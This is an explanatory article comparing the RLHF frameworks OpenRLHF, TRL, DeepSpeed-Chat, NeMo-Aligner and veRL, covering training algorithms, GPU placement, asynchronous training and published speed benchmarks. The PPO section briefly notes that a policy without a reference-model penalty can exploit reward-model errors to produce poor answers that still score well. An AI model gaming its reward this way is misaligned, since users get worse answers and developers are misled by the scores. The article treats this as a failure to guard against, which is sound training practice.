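# OpenRLHF compared with TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat, NeMo-Aligner and veRL

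## What an RLHF run does, and the five frameworks that carry it out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and training then adjusts a language model so that its own answers score higher. A run uses several large models, often spread over dozens or hundreds of GPUs. An RLHF framework is the software that starts these models, moves data between them and updates their weights. Five open-source frameworks are OpenRLHF, Hugging Face's TRL, Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner and veRL, which began at ByteDance.

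### The three stages

The usual RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, takes a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trains it to imitate example answers. Without this stage, the model is very unlikely to follow a user's instructions.

Developers next train a reward model to score answers. They typically take the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. This training uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%.

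Reinforcement learning is the third stage, and most of the engineering in the five frameworks goes into it. The first two stages resemble ordinary fine-tuning, as Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues point out in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023). In their example run with a 13-billion-parameter model, the third stage took 10.8 of 13.6 hours. (Their reward model had only 350 million parameters, which helps explain why the second stage took a mere fifteen minutes.)

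### One step of PPO

The classic algorithm for the third stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses four models. PPO trains the actor and the critic and keeps the reference model and the reward model frozen. The actor, also called the policy, is the language model that RLHF is meant to improve. The critic predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. The reference model is a copy of the fine-tuned model. Shen and colleagues initialize the actor from the fine-tuned model and the critic from the reward model.

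A step begins with generation, in which the actor receives a batch of prompts and writes an answer to each, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each answer is called a rollout.

The reward model then scores each finished answer, though on tasks such as mathematics a program that checks the result can do this instead. The reference model computes the probability of each token, and the training code subtracts a penalty that grows as the actor's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Without that penalty, the actor can learn to exploit the reward model's errors and produce poor answers that still score well. The critic makes its prediction at every token.

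The update then turns all this into an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better things went than the critic predicted. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. PPO limits how far a single batch can push. If ρ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises

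min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable. The critic also learns from the rewards that actually arrived, and the next step starts with the new actor. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, observes that the algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they constrain updates.

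### What the other algorithms change

The choice of algorithm decides which models have to fit in memory, and whether the actor has to generate anything at all.

| Algorithm | Models in training | Frozen models | Training signal | Answers generated during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | actor, critic | reference, reward model (or a checking program) | score of each answer against the critic's prediction | one or more per prompt |
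| GRPO | actor | reference, reward model (or a checking program) | score of each answer against its group | several per prompt |
| RLOO | actor | reference, reward model (or a checking program) | score of each answer against the others | several per prompt |
| DPO | actor | reference | pairs, one answer preferred | none |
| KTO | actor | reference | single answers marked good or bad | none |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. It removes the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the actor, so the saving is one of the two models in training. In the critic's place, GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r as

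Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without a critic as well. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied it to RLHF, compares each of k answers with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose the actor writes four answers to a mathematics problem and a checking program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For GRPO, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four inside the square root, gives ±0.87.) For RLOO, the other three rewards average 1/3 for a correct answer and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3.

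Here the two formulas differ only in scale. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, starts to matter when results are lopsided. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets +1.73 under GRPO and +1 under RLOO, which are 73% and 50% higher than in the first example. GRPO thus puts relatively more weight on prompts that the actor almost always fails or almost always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

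With both methods, if all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from the prompt, despite the time spent generating the answers. The experiments in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) work around this by collecting answers with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updating the actor's weights only when the buffer holds a full batch.

Dropping the critic can also increase the amount of generation. GRPO users often sample many more answers per prompt than PPO users do, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for its R1 model, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. In their basic form, GRPO and RLOO also give every token of an answer the same advantage, whereas a critic can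 in principle locate the point where a long answer went wrong. How much this helps depends on how accurate the critic is.

GRPO needs no estimated reward model when a program can check the answers, but for open-ended writing it needs one just as PPO does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents GRPO as a method that needs no estimated reward model, without this distinction, which is likely to mislead someone planning a run.

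Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes much more. It trains the actor directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no rollouts. For each answer, the training code takes the log of its probability under the actor and subtracts the log of its probability under the reference model. Call the result d. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · (d_preferred − d_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the actor raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, above the rejected one's. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs: Hugging Face's *TRL* package page describes it as learning from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. That suits a company whose data consist of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

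Standard DPO and KTO learn only from answers already in the dataset, so running them is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who needs only these methods can ignore most of the differences between the five frameworks. Self-play fine-tuning, which NeMo-Aligner also offers, is one hybrid. It uses DPO's loss, but an earlier copy of the model writes new answers, which serve as the rejected half of each pair.

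### The computing terms

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's widely used H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because each weight also has a gradient (the direction in which to change it) and optimizer state (running averages of past gradients). ZeRO, a method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, splits weights, gradients and optimizer state across GPUs that process different data; PyTorch's equivalent is FSDP. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, while pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM library combines both with data parallelism, in which copies of the model work on different data. Ray starts, places and coordinates programs across the machines of a cluster.

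During generation, the model must run once for every new token. Yao and colleagues put generation at about 20% of the computation in DeepSpeed-Chat's benchmark, but it can take a large part of the time because the GPU spends that time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating. Inference engines, such as vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, are software built to generate text fast. They rely on a KV cache, which stores attention results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

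### The five frameworks

TRL is the oldest of the five frameworks. Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026 and dates the first commit to more than six years earlier. Its announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), describes a general-purpose library that aims for simple code and low hardware demands, down to a single GPU. It also says that the developers prefer duplicated code, which is unusual, to shared structures that the next algorithm may break. PPO made a separate reward model look essential, DPO made it optional, and GRPO brought rewards back in the form of checking programs. Development is fast, and by 10 September Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, was describing features of version 1.14. TRL's stable core now follows semantic versioning, in which version numbers flag breaking changes, but its experimental features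 may change or disappear in any release.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed team presented DeepSpeed-Chat in an August 2023 paper. They wanted to make the InstructGPT recipe cheap and accessible, and one script takes a pretrained model through all three stages. The examples use Meta's OPT models from 2022. DeepSpeed-Chat is a folder in Microsoft's DeepSpeed examples repository, which users clone to install it. A team considering it in late 2026 therefore can't tell from the DeepSpeed library's version number whether anyone still maintains the RLHF code, and would need to check the dates and content of recent commits to the folder. Hugging Face left DeepSpeed-Chat out of a comparison of nine post-training libraries in March 2026, but that is weak evidence of neglect, since the comparison also omits NVIDIA's current library.

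OpenRLHF followed in August 2023, from a group of developers around Jian Hu. They credit DeepSpeed-Chat as one of the projects whose code design they consulted early on. They wanted to train models of 70 billion parameters or more directly in Hugging Face's format, without a heavyweight training library, so they combined Ray to coordinate the models, vLLM to generate and DeepSpeed to train. The project added a new algorithm in September 2026 and had reached version 0.11.2 by mid-October. It now offers a second training backend, Molt, which the developers recommend over DeepSpeed for models of up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

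veRL is the open-source version of HybridFlow, a design that Guangming Sheng and colleagues published in 2024. ByteDance's Seed team started it and a wider community now maintains it. Its purpose is flexibility at large scale: a researcher can write a new training algorithm in a few lines and choose separately between training libraries (FSDP or Megatron-LM), between inference engines, and between ways of assigning models to GPUs. The package history in ByteDance's *verl* (2026) dates version 0.8.0 to 1 June 2026, and by mid-November verl, as the project spells its own name, stood at 0.9.1. Neither veRL nor OpenRLHF has yet reached a version 1.0.

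NeMo-Aligner, which Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA described in 2024, was aimed at the largest models. It builds on Megatron-LM, generates with TensorRT-LLM and scales to more than a thousand GPUs. NVIDIA used it to train the Instruct and Reward versions of its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. It is the only one of the five frameworks that its maker has formally retired. According to a mirrored copy of the project's page, NVIDIA declared the repository no longer actively maintained as of 15 May 2025 and archived it on 19 November 2025. The software index Ecosyste.ms carries the same May notice.

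The notice recommends replacing NeMo-Aligner with NeMo RL, a separate library. NeMo RL uses Ray for coordination, and NVIDIA lists vLLM as its inference engine and both Megatron and plain PyTorch for training. For runs on up to about 1,000 GPUs, users can load Hugging Face models without converting them. In these respects NeMo RL is closer to OpenRLHF and veRL than to NeMo-Aligner, and benchmark results for NeMo-Aligner do not apply to NeMo RL.

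## Dividing the models among GPUs

PPO uses four models, and in this example each has 7 billion parameters. The actor and the critic are trained, which in ordinary mixed precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for optimizer state, including a 32-bit copy of the weight. They therefore take about 112 GB each. The reference model and the reward model need only their weights, at 14 GB each. Together the four models take about 252 GB of the 640 GB on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs.

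The other 388 GB soon fill up. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, and generation needs room for the KV cache. A 7B Llama 2 model caches about half a megabyte per token, so a 1,024-token prompt and an answer of the same length together take up about 1 GB. Even with all 388 GB free for the cache, generating a batch of 1,024 such answers would take about three rounds. Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, cuts the budget from 252 GB to 140 GB, and also replacing the reward model with a checking program cuts it to 126 GB.

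None of the eight GPUs can hold 112 GB, so the framework has to split the models among them. If the four models are spread evenly over all eight, they take 31.5 GB on each GPU but have to run one at a time. Giving each model two GPUs of its own lets the actor and the critic train at the same time. However, the actor's GPUs then hold 56 GB each while the reward model's hold only 7 GB each, and the other six GPUs are idle while the actor generates answers.

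### DeepSpeed-Chat

DeepSpeed-Chat puts all the models on the same GPUs and runs them in turn, but training and generation work best with different layouts of the actor. Under ZeRO, each GPU stores a slice of every layer and fetches the rest whenever it computes that layer. One fetch serves thousands of tokens in training but would serve only one new token per answer in generation.

Yao and colleagues therefore built the Hybrid Engine, which trains the actor under ZeRO and changes the layout of its weights for generation. If the actor fits on one GPU, each GPU generates with a full copy. If not, the engine uses tensor parallelism, so the weights stay in place and the GPUs exchange only intermediate results. The engine also rearranges memory at each switch between training and generation to make room for the KV cache.

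The DeepSpeed-Chat paper reports training models of up to 13 billion parameters on a single 80 GB GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, the actor alone would need 208 GB, so training at that size presumably depends on memory-saving methods such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

### TRL

TRL's standard GRPO trainer also works in turns. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) describes a training step that runs from generation to the update and then sends the new weights to vLLM, with each phase finishing before the next begins. Users decide where vLLM runs. By default, according to Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration*, it runs inside the training process and shares its GPUs, so the two can compete for memory, though a sleep mode reduces vLLM's use. In server mode, vLLM has its own GPUs, for instance four out of eight, and the trainer sends it prompts over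 HTTP.

Training in server mode is still synchronous. The trainer waits for the last answer in the batch, and both sides wait while the weights are transferred, so the training GPUs and the generation GPUs each sit idle for part of every step. One setting reduces this idle time by taking several gradient steps on the same rollouts.

TRL has a separate, still experimental trainer that runs generation and training at the same time. TRL's *Asynchronous GRPO*, written for version 1.3, describes a background worker that keeps requesting answers from a vLLM server while the main process trains on other GPUs. The trainer discards any rollout that is too many weight updates old. In that version, distributed runs needed FSDP2, the newer form of PyTorch's FSDP, and could not use ZeRO. The developers intend to keep this trainer minimal and advise users who need more to copy the code and adapt it. Hugging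 Face's *TRL documentation* now also lists an experimental asynchronous trainer for distillation, with the same staleness limit.

### NeMo-Aligner

NeMo-Aligner runs two jobs, one holding the actor and the reference model and the other holding the critic and the reward model. Shen and colleagues chose these pairs because the two models in each pair have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Each job can therefore keep one set of weights in CPU memory and swap it in when needed. In the 7B example, this would free 14 GB of GPU memory in each job.

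The jobs communicate through PyTriton, NVIDIA's Python server software, and can even run on different clusters. The requests don't block, so the critic can evaluate one set of answers while the actor generates the next. This asynchronous communication differs from asynchronous training, which uses rollouts from older weights. The user has to balance the two jobs. Scoring by the critic and reward model should take about as long as generation plus the reference model's pass, and the critic's training should take no longer than the actor's training plus the preparation of its inference engine. With 70B models, 64 GPUs for the actor and 32 for the critic, the actor waited only 0.01 seconds per step for the critic.

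NeMo-Aligner uses Megatron for training. Before the first generation, TensorRT-LLM compiles the actor into an optimised engine, which is slow, and the engine stays in GPU memory for the whole run. After each update, NeMo-Aligner writes the new weights into the engine, which took 3.1 seconds of a 53.7-second step in the same test. Because the engine takes up memory during training, the trainer saves space by discarding activations and recomputing them when needed. For generation, NeMo-Aligner drops pipeline parallelism and uses only tensor parallelism if memory allows, which avoids traffic between machines.

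### OpenRLHF and Molt

OpenRLHF uses Ray to start DeepSpeed trainers and vLLM engines as separate programs and to assign GPUs to each. In its original layout, every model has its own GPUs, and the actor exists twice, once in the trainer and once in vLLM, so the trainer must send the new weights over the network to vLLM after every step. For a 70B actor, that is 140 GB. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this transfer takes up to 36.4% of a step's time when training and generation use different GPUs.

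OpenRLHF now also has a colocated mode, called the Hybrid Engine, which shares only its name with DeepSpeed-Chat's. All models and vLLM use the same GPUs, and sleep settings free vLLM's memory during training and DeepSpeed's during generation. The example command on OpenRLHF's package page trains 8B models on eight GPUs and lets vLLM use half of each GPU's memory. If the GPUs have 80 GB, vLLM can use 40 GB, and by the 16-byte count the four models need another 36 GB per GPU. Without sleep modes, 4 GB would remain for activations.

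The third mode is asynchronous. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes a queue between generation and training that holds one batch by default. Because vLLM has to keep generating, this mode does not work with vLLM's sleep setting, and the option that normally colocates everything colocates only the DeepSpeed models.

All three modes share a limit of ZeRO, which divides the storage of a model but not the computation, so every GPU still assembles each full layer and processes each full text. This is especially wasteful for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The GPUs fetch every expert, including those that no token uses. To address this, *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces DeepSpeed with a trainer built on FSDP2. The trainer can also use tensor parallelism, place different experts on different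 GPUs (expert parallelism) and divide long texts (context parallelism). It reads Hugging Face models directly, without converting them to Megatron's format.

OpenRLHF presents Molt as a new backend, but switching to it involves more than changing a setting. Hu and colleagues describe Molt as a separate framework that grew out of OpenRLHF, and its code is in an NVIDIA repository. Their largest test trained GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 753 billion parameters, on 256 GPUs for 28 updates. The average reward stayed level, so the test is good evidence that the layout works at that size but little evidence about learning.

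Hu and colleagues also list OpenRLHF as having no tensor, expert or context parallelism, which understates what it supports. OpenRLHF's package page documents a setting for tensor parallelism in training and another for RingAttention, which divides long texts among GPUs. The page doesn't mention expert parallelism, which is the important gap for the largest mixture-of-experts models.

### veRL

veRL's design starts from a question of control. If one program issues every instruction to every GPU, it becomes a bottleneck, because a large language model involves a huge number of operations. Training libraries therefore run a copy of the same program on each GPU. But to connect four models in this way, a developer has to write matching send and receive commands into each model's code, and a change to one model means changing the others.

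Sheng and colleagues combine the two approaches. A single controller, built on Ray, directs the models to generate, score and then train. Within each model, the GPUs run their own distributed program without going through the controller. The controller does little work because there are only a few models, and the data move directly between GPUs. PPO takes eight lines of controller code. The user assigns each model to a pool of GPUs, and models with the same pool are colocated. A search program can also choose the layout. Four models can be grouped in 15 ways, from all sharing one pool to each having its own, and the program estimates the speed of each grouping with different numbers of GPUs. The search takes at most half an hour.

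The actor still has to change layout between training and generation. Let M be the size of its weights and let p, t and d be the degrees of pipeline, tensor and data parallelism in training. In generation, the first two become p_g and t_g. Sheng and colleagues compare three schemes by what each GPU must do at the switch:

| | DeepSpeed-Chat | veRL with ordinary grouping | veRL as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
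| Weights gathered | (tpd − 1)/(tpd) · M | (tp − 1)/(tp) · M | (tp − t_g·p_g)/(t_g·p_g·t·p) · M |
| Peak memory for weights | M | M | M/(t_g·p_g) |
| Duplicate weights | M/(tpd) | M/(tp) | 0 |

Suppose a 7B actor with M = 14 GB trains on 16 GPUs in the layout 1-8-2, meaning one pipeline stage, eight-way tensor parallelism and two copies of the model. It generates with two-way tensor parallelism. Under DeepSpeed-Chat's scheme, each GPU gathers 15/16 of the model, about 13.1 GB, and holds all 14 GB at its peak. With ordinary grouping, each GPU gathers 12.25 GB. Under veRL's scheme, each GPU gathers 6/16 of the model, or 5.25 GB, and never holds more than 7 GB.

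The last result follows from how veRL groups GPUs. In training, each GPU holds an eighth of the model (1.75 GB), and for generation it needs half (7 GB). Fetching the difference is enough only if the eighth it already holds lies inside that half, which ordinary grouping does not ensure. Suppose four GPUs hold quarters 1 to 4 of a model. Ordinary grouping assigns the halves alternately, so GPU 2 has to generate with the second half. Its own quarter is in the first half, so it can't use that quarter for generation but must keep it for the next round of training. veRL gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4, so every GPU can reuse the weights it holds.

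In tests with up to 128 A100 GPUs, this cut the time for the switch by 55.2% on average, or 11.7 seconds. The largest reduction, with 70B models, was 78.2 seconds, or 89.1%, which implies a fall from about 88 seconds to under 10. The comparison used 2024 versions of the other frameworks, and OpenRLHF's time included copying weights between separate sets of GPUs.

Changing the layout for generation is worthwhile because it makes generation much faster. On 16 GPUs with the 1-8-2 training layout, two-way tensor parallelism cut generation time for a 7B actor by 60.3% compared with eight-way. For a 13B actor, four-way was best and cut the time by 36.4%. Splitting the model less than this did not help, because each GPU then needed room for a larger KV cache.

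### Colocated or separate

Sheng and colleagues also tested placement separately by running PPO in veRL with the other frameworks' layouts. Because the rest of the code was the same, the results are more informative about placement than a comparison between frameworks would be. Colocating all models was fastest from 16 to 64 GPUs. NeMo-Aligner's layout, which splits the models into two pairs, was fastest for 34B models on 96 and 128 GPUs and for 13B models on 96. For 13B models on 128 GPUs, full separation was fastest, with half of the GPUs assigned to the actor, a quarter to the critic, and an eighth to each of the two frozen models.

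The pattern was similar with 13B actor and reference models and 70B critic and reward models. Colocation outperformed the alternatives by 44.8% on average up to 64 GPUs, and the split was best at 96. At 128 GPUs, the best layout put the critic alone on 64 GPUs and the other three models on the other 64.

The batch size stayed the same, which explains the change. When that batch is spread over 128 GPUs, each GPU has little work to do between rounds of communication, so smaller groups working in parallel become more efficient. A larger batch would therefore move the crossover. The experiment also fixed every answer at 1,024 tokens, so it did not test runs in which some answers are thirty times longer than others. Such runs have since made separate placement popular.

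The paper's comparison of frameworks still circulates, but several entries no longer hold:

| Framework | Entry in 2024 | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | every model on separate GPUs | separate, colocated or asynchronous |
| OpenRLHF | training with ZeRO | ZeRO, with tensor parallelism and RingAttention as options; Molt as an alternative |
| NeMo-Aligner | same division of the actor in training and generation | tensor parallelism alone for generation, where memory allows |
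| veRL | training with Megatron-style parallelism, ZeRO or FSDP | Megatron or FSDP, according to Hugging Face's 2026 survey |

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In a synchronous run with separate placement, the training GPUs sit idle while answers are generated, and longer answers make them wait longer. In Hugging Face's example, a GRPO step has 64 prompts with eight answers each. A 32B model on one H100 needs about 14 minutes to generate the answers if each has 2,000 tokens, and 3.7 hours if each has 32,000. Eight GPUs would cut the longer time to about 28 minutes, assuming speed rises in proportion to the number of GPUs.

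Asynchronous training lets the inference engine and the trainer run at the same time. The inference engine puts finished rollouts into a buffer, and the trainer takes batches from it and sends back new weights at intervals. This normally requires placing the two on separate GPUs, but separate placement does not by itself make training asynchronous. AMD points out in a guide to veRL that veRL's asynchronous trainer can also run synchronously, with no stale rollouts allowed.

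In Hu and colleagues' test of a 1.5B model on 16 GPUs, Molt completed 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours asynchronously and 164.77 hours synchronously, a 2.40-fold speedup. Halfway through, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.80% for the asynchronous run and 48.91% for the synchronous one. With a fixed division of GPUs, overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed, and only when the two take equally long. The rest of the speedup probably came from no longer waiting for the slowest rollout in each batch.

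Their diagram of synchronous training shows two pools of GPUs that take turns sitting idle, which is a weak baseline. A colocated run would use all 16 GPUs for both phases. If answers were equally long and speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, this run would be as fast as a perfectly balanced asynchronous one, because no GPU would be idle in either. The case for asynchronous training therefore depends on answers varying in length and on imperfect scaling. It is strong for long reasoning and for agents that wait on outside tools, and much weaker for short chat answers.

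The actor may learn from answers it would no longer give. Frameworks limit this in three main ways, and many combine them. They can discard rollouts beyond a certain age, which wastes the compute used to generate them. They can also keep the buffer short, or weight each token by the probability ratio ρ from PPO's formula, which keeps all the data but makes updates noisier. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, a guide to NeMo RL, marks this weighting as required for convergence.

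New weights can also arrive while an answer is still being generated. veRL's asynchronous mode saves the unfinished answer and resumes it after the update, and OpenRLHF and Molt can pause vLLM and do the same. One answer may then contain tokens from two versions of the actor, so the trainer needs each token's probability as recorded when the token was generated.

A model can still learn from rollouts that are several updates old. Hu and colleagues trained a 30B mixture-of-experts model to use a Python tool for 1,464 updates, with rollouts about eight updates old, and its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.38% to 66.36%. They used their own algorithm, FlashREINFORCE, so the result may not hold for plain GRPO at the same lag. The more cautious advice in OpenRLHF's tuning guide is to confirm that a recipe converges in synchronous mode first, and then start with a queue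 of one.

### Signs of a bad layout

The timing of an out-of-memory error helps identify its cause. An error at startup often means that the inference engine has reserved too much GPU memory. An error during the update suggests that stored activations are taking up too much memory, and smaller batches or gradient checkpointing (recomputing activations instead of storing them) should help. An error at the switch between phases suggests that gathering the weights took too much memory or that the engine hasn't released its own.

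OpenRLHF also advises turning off colocation when memory errors occur, but that helps only if there are spare GPUs. In the opening example, giving each model two of the eight GPUs would raise memory use on each of the actor's GPUs from 31.5 GB to 56 GB, before any room is set aside for vLLM.

Idle GPUs are easy to miss because they cause no error message. OpenRLHF logs the time for generation, training and weight transfer separately. If an asynchronous trainer keeps waiting for rollouts, it has too many GPUs and the inference engine has too few. If rollouts pile up and go stale, the trainer needs a larger share of the GPUs.

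When a few answers in a batch are much longer than the rest, the generation GPUs fall idle one after another as they finish. Adding GPUs helps little, because the longest answer still has to be generated one token at a time. NeMo-Aligner can send more prompts to GPUs that finish early, which evens out the load but doesn't shorten the longest answer. Lowering the maximum answer length shortens it, but may cut off correct reasoning. Asynchronous training lets the trainer work on other answers in the meantime.

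## Speed benchmarks and what they measured

Most published speed comparisons of the five frameworks come from the developers of whichever framework won. In 2023, Yao and colleagues compared DeepSpeed-Chat with Hugging Face models under plain data parallelism. In 2024, Hu, Wu and colleagues timed OpenRLHF against DeepSpeed-Chat, and Sheng and colleagues tested veRL against three rivals. Shen and colleagues timed only NeMo-Aligner, varying the number of GPUs and switching off individual optimisations. In 2025, Hu, Wu and colleagues reported in a rewritten *OpenRLHF* paper for the EMNLP conference that OpenRLHF had overtaken veRL.

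Three groups outside these projects have also published timings. Red Hat (2025) used veRL and TRL as baselines for its own GRPO library, and *RLHFSpec* (2025) compares a method for faster generation with veRL and OpenRLHF. Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, who had no framework to promote, timed veRL and TRL to find the faster one for their own training (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, 2025).

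| Test | Frameworks and versions | GPUs | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | DeepSpeed-Chat, Hugging Face with data parallelism | 8 A100 (40 GB) | PPO, 256-token prompts and answers | DeepSpeed-Chat 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | OpenRLHF, tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | 16 or 32 A800 | PPO, Llama 2, 7B to 70B | OpenRLHF 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | veRL, DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0, OpenRLHF 0.2.5, NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 8 to 128 A100 | PPO, Llama, 7B to 70B, 1,024-token answers | veRL on average 3.67, 3.25 and 12.52 times as fast |
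| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | NeMo-Aligner only | 192 and 768 H100 | PPO, Llama 3 70B | 3.35 times as fast on four times the GPUs |
| Red Hat, April 2025 | veRL 0.2.0.post2, TRL 0.16.0 | 16 H100 | GRPO, 1.5B, texts up to 8,192 tokens | veRL about 8 to 10 times as fast (implied) |
| Hu and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenRLHF 0.8.5, veRL 0.4.0 | 8 H200 | DAPO, 1.5B to 14B, answers up to 1K to 8K tokens | OpenRLHF 1.03 to 1.56 times as fast |
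| Hu and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenRLHF, TRL | same for both | GRPO, one pass through GSM8K | 1,657 against 5,189 seconds |
| *RLHFSpec*, December 2025 | veRL (commit 0759489), OpenRLHF | 8 L40S | Llama 3.1 8B, answers up to 2,048 tokens | veRL about twice as fast (implied) |
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | veRL, TRL | rate per GPU | GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | veRL 2.0 and 2.5 times as fast |

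GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The implied results come from dividing one published speedup by another, so they are rougher than direct measurements.

### Where OpenRLHF gained on DeepSpeed-Chat

The 2024 OpenRLHF paper breaks its timings down by phase, which makes it more useful than a single speedup. For 7B models on 16 A800s, a version of the A100 sold in China, one pass of PPO over 1,024 prompts took the following number of seconds:

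| Phase | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 | 263 | −327 |
| Moving weights between training and generation | 66 | 4 | −61 |
| Computing probabilities and rewards | 74 | 33 | −41 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | +45 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | −384 |

Faster generation accounts for 85% of the net time saved. vLLM's advantage was larger than it appears in the table, because OpenRLHF generated on only four GPUs while DeepSpeed-Chat used all 16. Generation took about 1,050 GPU-seconds under OpenRLHF and 9,440 under DeepSpeed-Chat, a ninefold difference.

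The same division of GPUs probably explains why OpenRLHF was slower in training. It gave the actor and the critic four GPUs each, so half of the machine did no training. OpenRLHF was also slower in the 13B run, where training took 197 seconds against DeepSpeed-Chat's 139. With 34B and 70B models, however, OpenRLHF trained in less than half of DeepSpeed-Chat's time. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to splitting the models less and moving fewer weights to and from CPU memory, which left room for larger batches on each GPU.

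The test was fairly generous to DeepSpeed-Chat, because the OpenRLHF developers moved its optimizer state to CPU memory to allow larger batches and fixed bugs that had stopped its Hybrid Engine from working with Llama 2.

In the 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues raise the speedup to 3.6, with 236.8 seconds for OpenRLHF against 855.09 for DeepSpeed-Chat. The DeepSpeed-Chat time matches the 2024 measurement for 7B models to the hundredth of a second, so they most likely reused it. They describe the hardware as identical for both frameworks but don't name it in their account of the test. If it was again 16 A800s, the comparison mainly shows that OpenRLHF became twice as fast within a year. If the new run used faster GPUs, the 3.6 is a poor measure of how the two frameworks compare.

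### Why veRL and OpenRLHF each beat the other

Sheng and colleagues found that veRL was 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF on average. In 2025, OpenRLHF's developers found that their framework was faster than veRL in all twelve configurations they tried. Both results can be correct because the tests had little in common.

The first test used OpenRLHF 0.2.5 with every model on its own GPUs. OpenRLHF had its colocated mode by version 0.8.5. Sheng and colleagues also turned off optimizer offload, which keeps optimizer state in CPU memory, for every framework. This ruled out the setup OpenRLHF's developers had chosen in their 2024 configurations, which used offload for all models. Offload frees GPU memory but adds transfer time, so disabling it may not have slowed OpenRLHF much.

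The tests also differed in answer length. Sheng and colleagues fixed it at 1,024 tokens because some of the frameworks might not be able to start a new answer as soon as another in the batch finished. OpenRLHF can do this through vLLM, so fixing the length removed one of its advantages over DeepSpeed-Chat and NeMo-Aligner. In the 2025 test, answers could stop anywhere below a limit.

The 2025 test also gave veRL less opportunity to use its main strengths. The test used no critic or reward model, so there were fewer models to arrange on the GPUs. It used ZeRO or FSDP for training, whereas Sheng and colleagues built their resharding method on Megatron-LM. All runs took place on a single machine with eight GPUs, so the results are useful to a laboratory with one such machine but provide little evidence about speed on 128 GPUs.

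OpenRLHF's lead over veRL was also smaller than its developers state. They give average speedups of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 for the three model sizes and describe them as geometric means, which for four ratios is the fourth root of their product. Dividing veRL's time per step by OpenRLHF's gives different averages:

| Model | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | Stated average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
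| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.39 |

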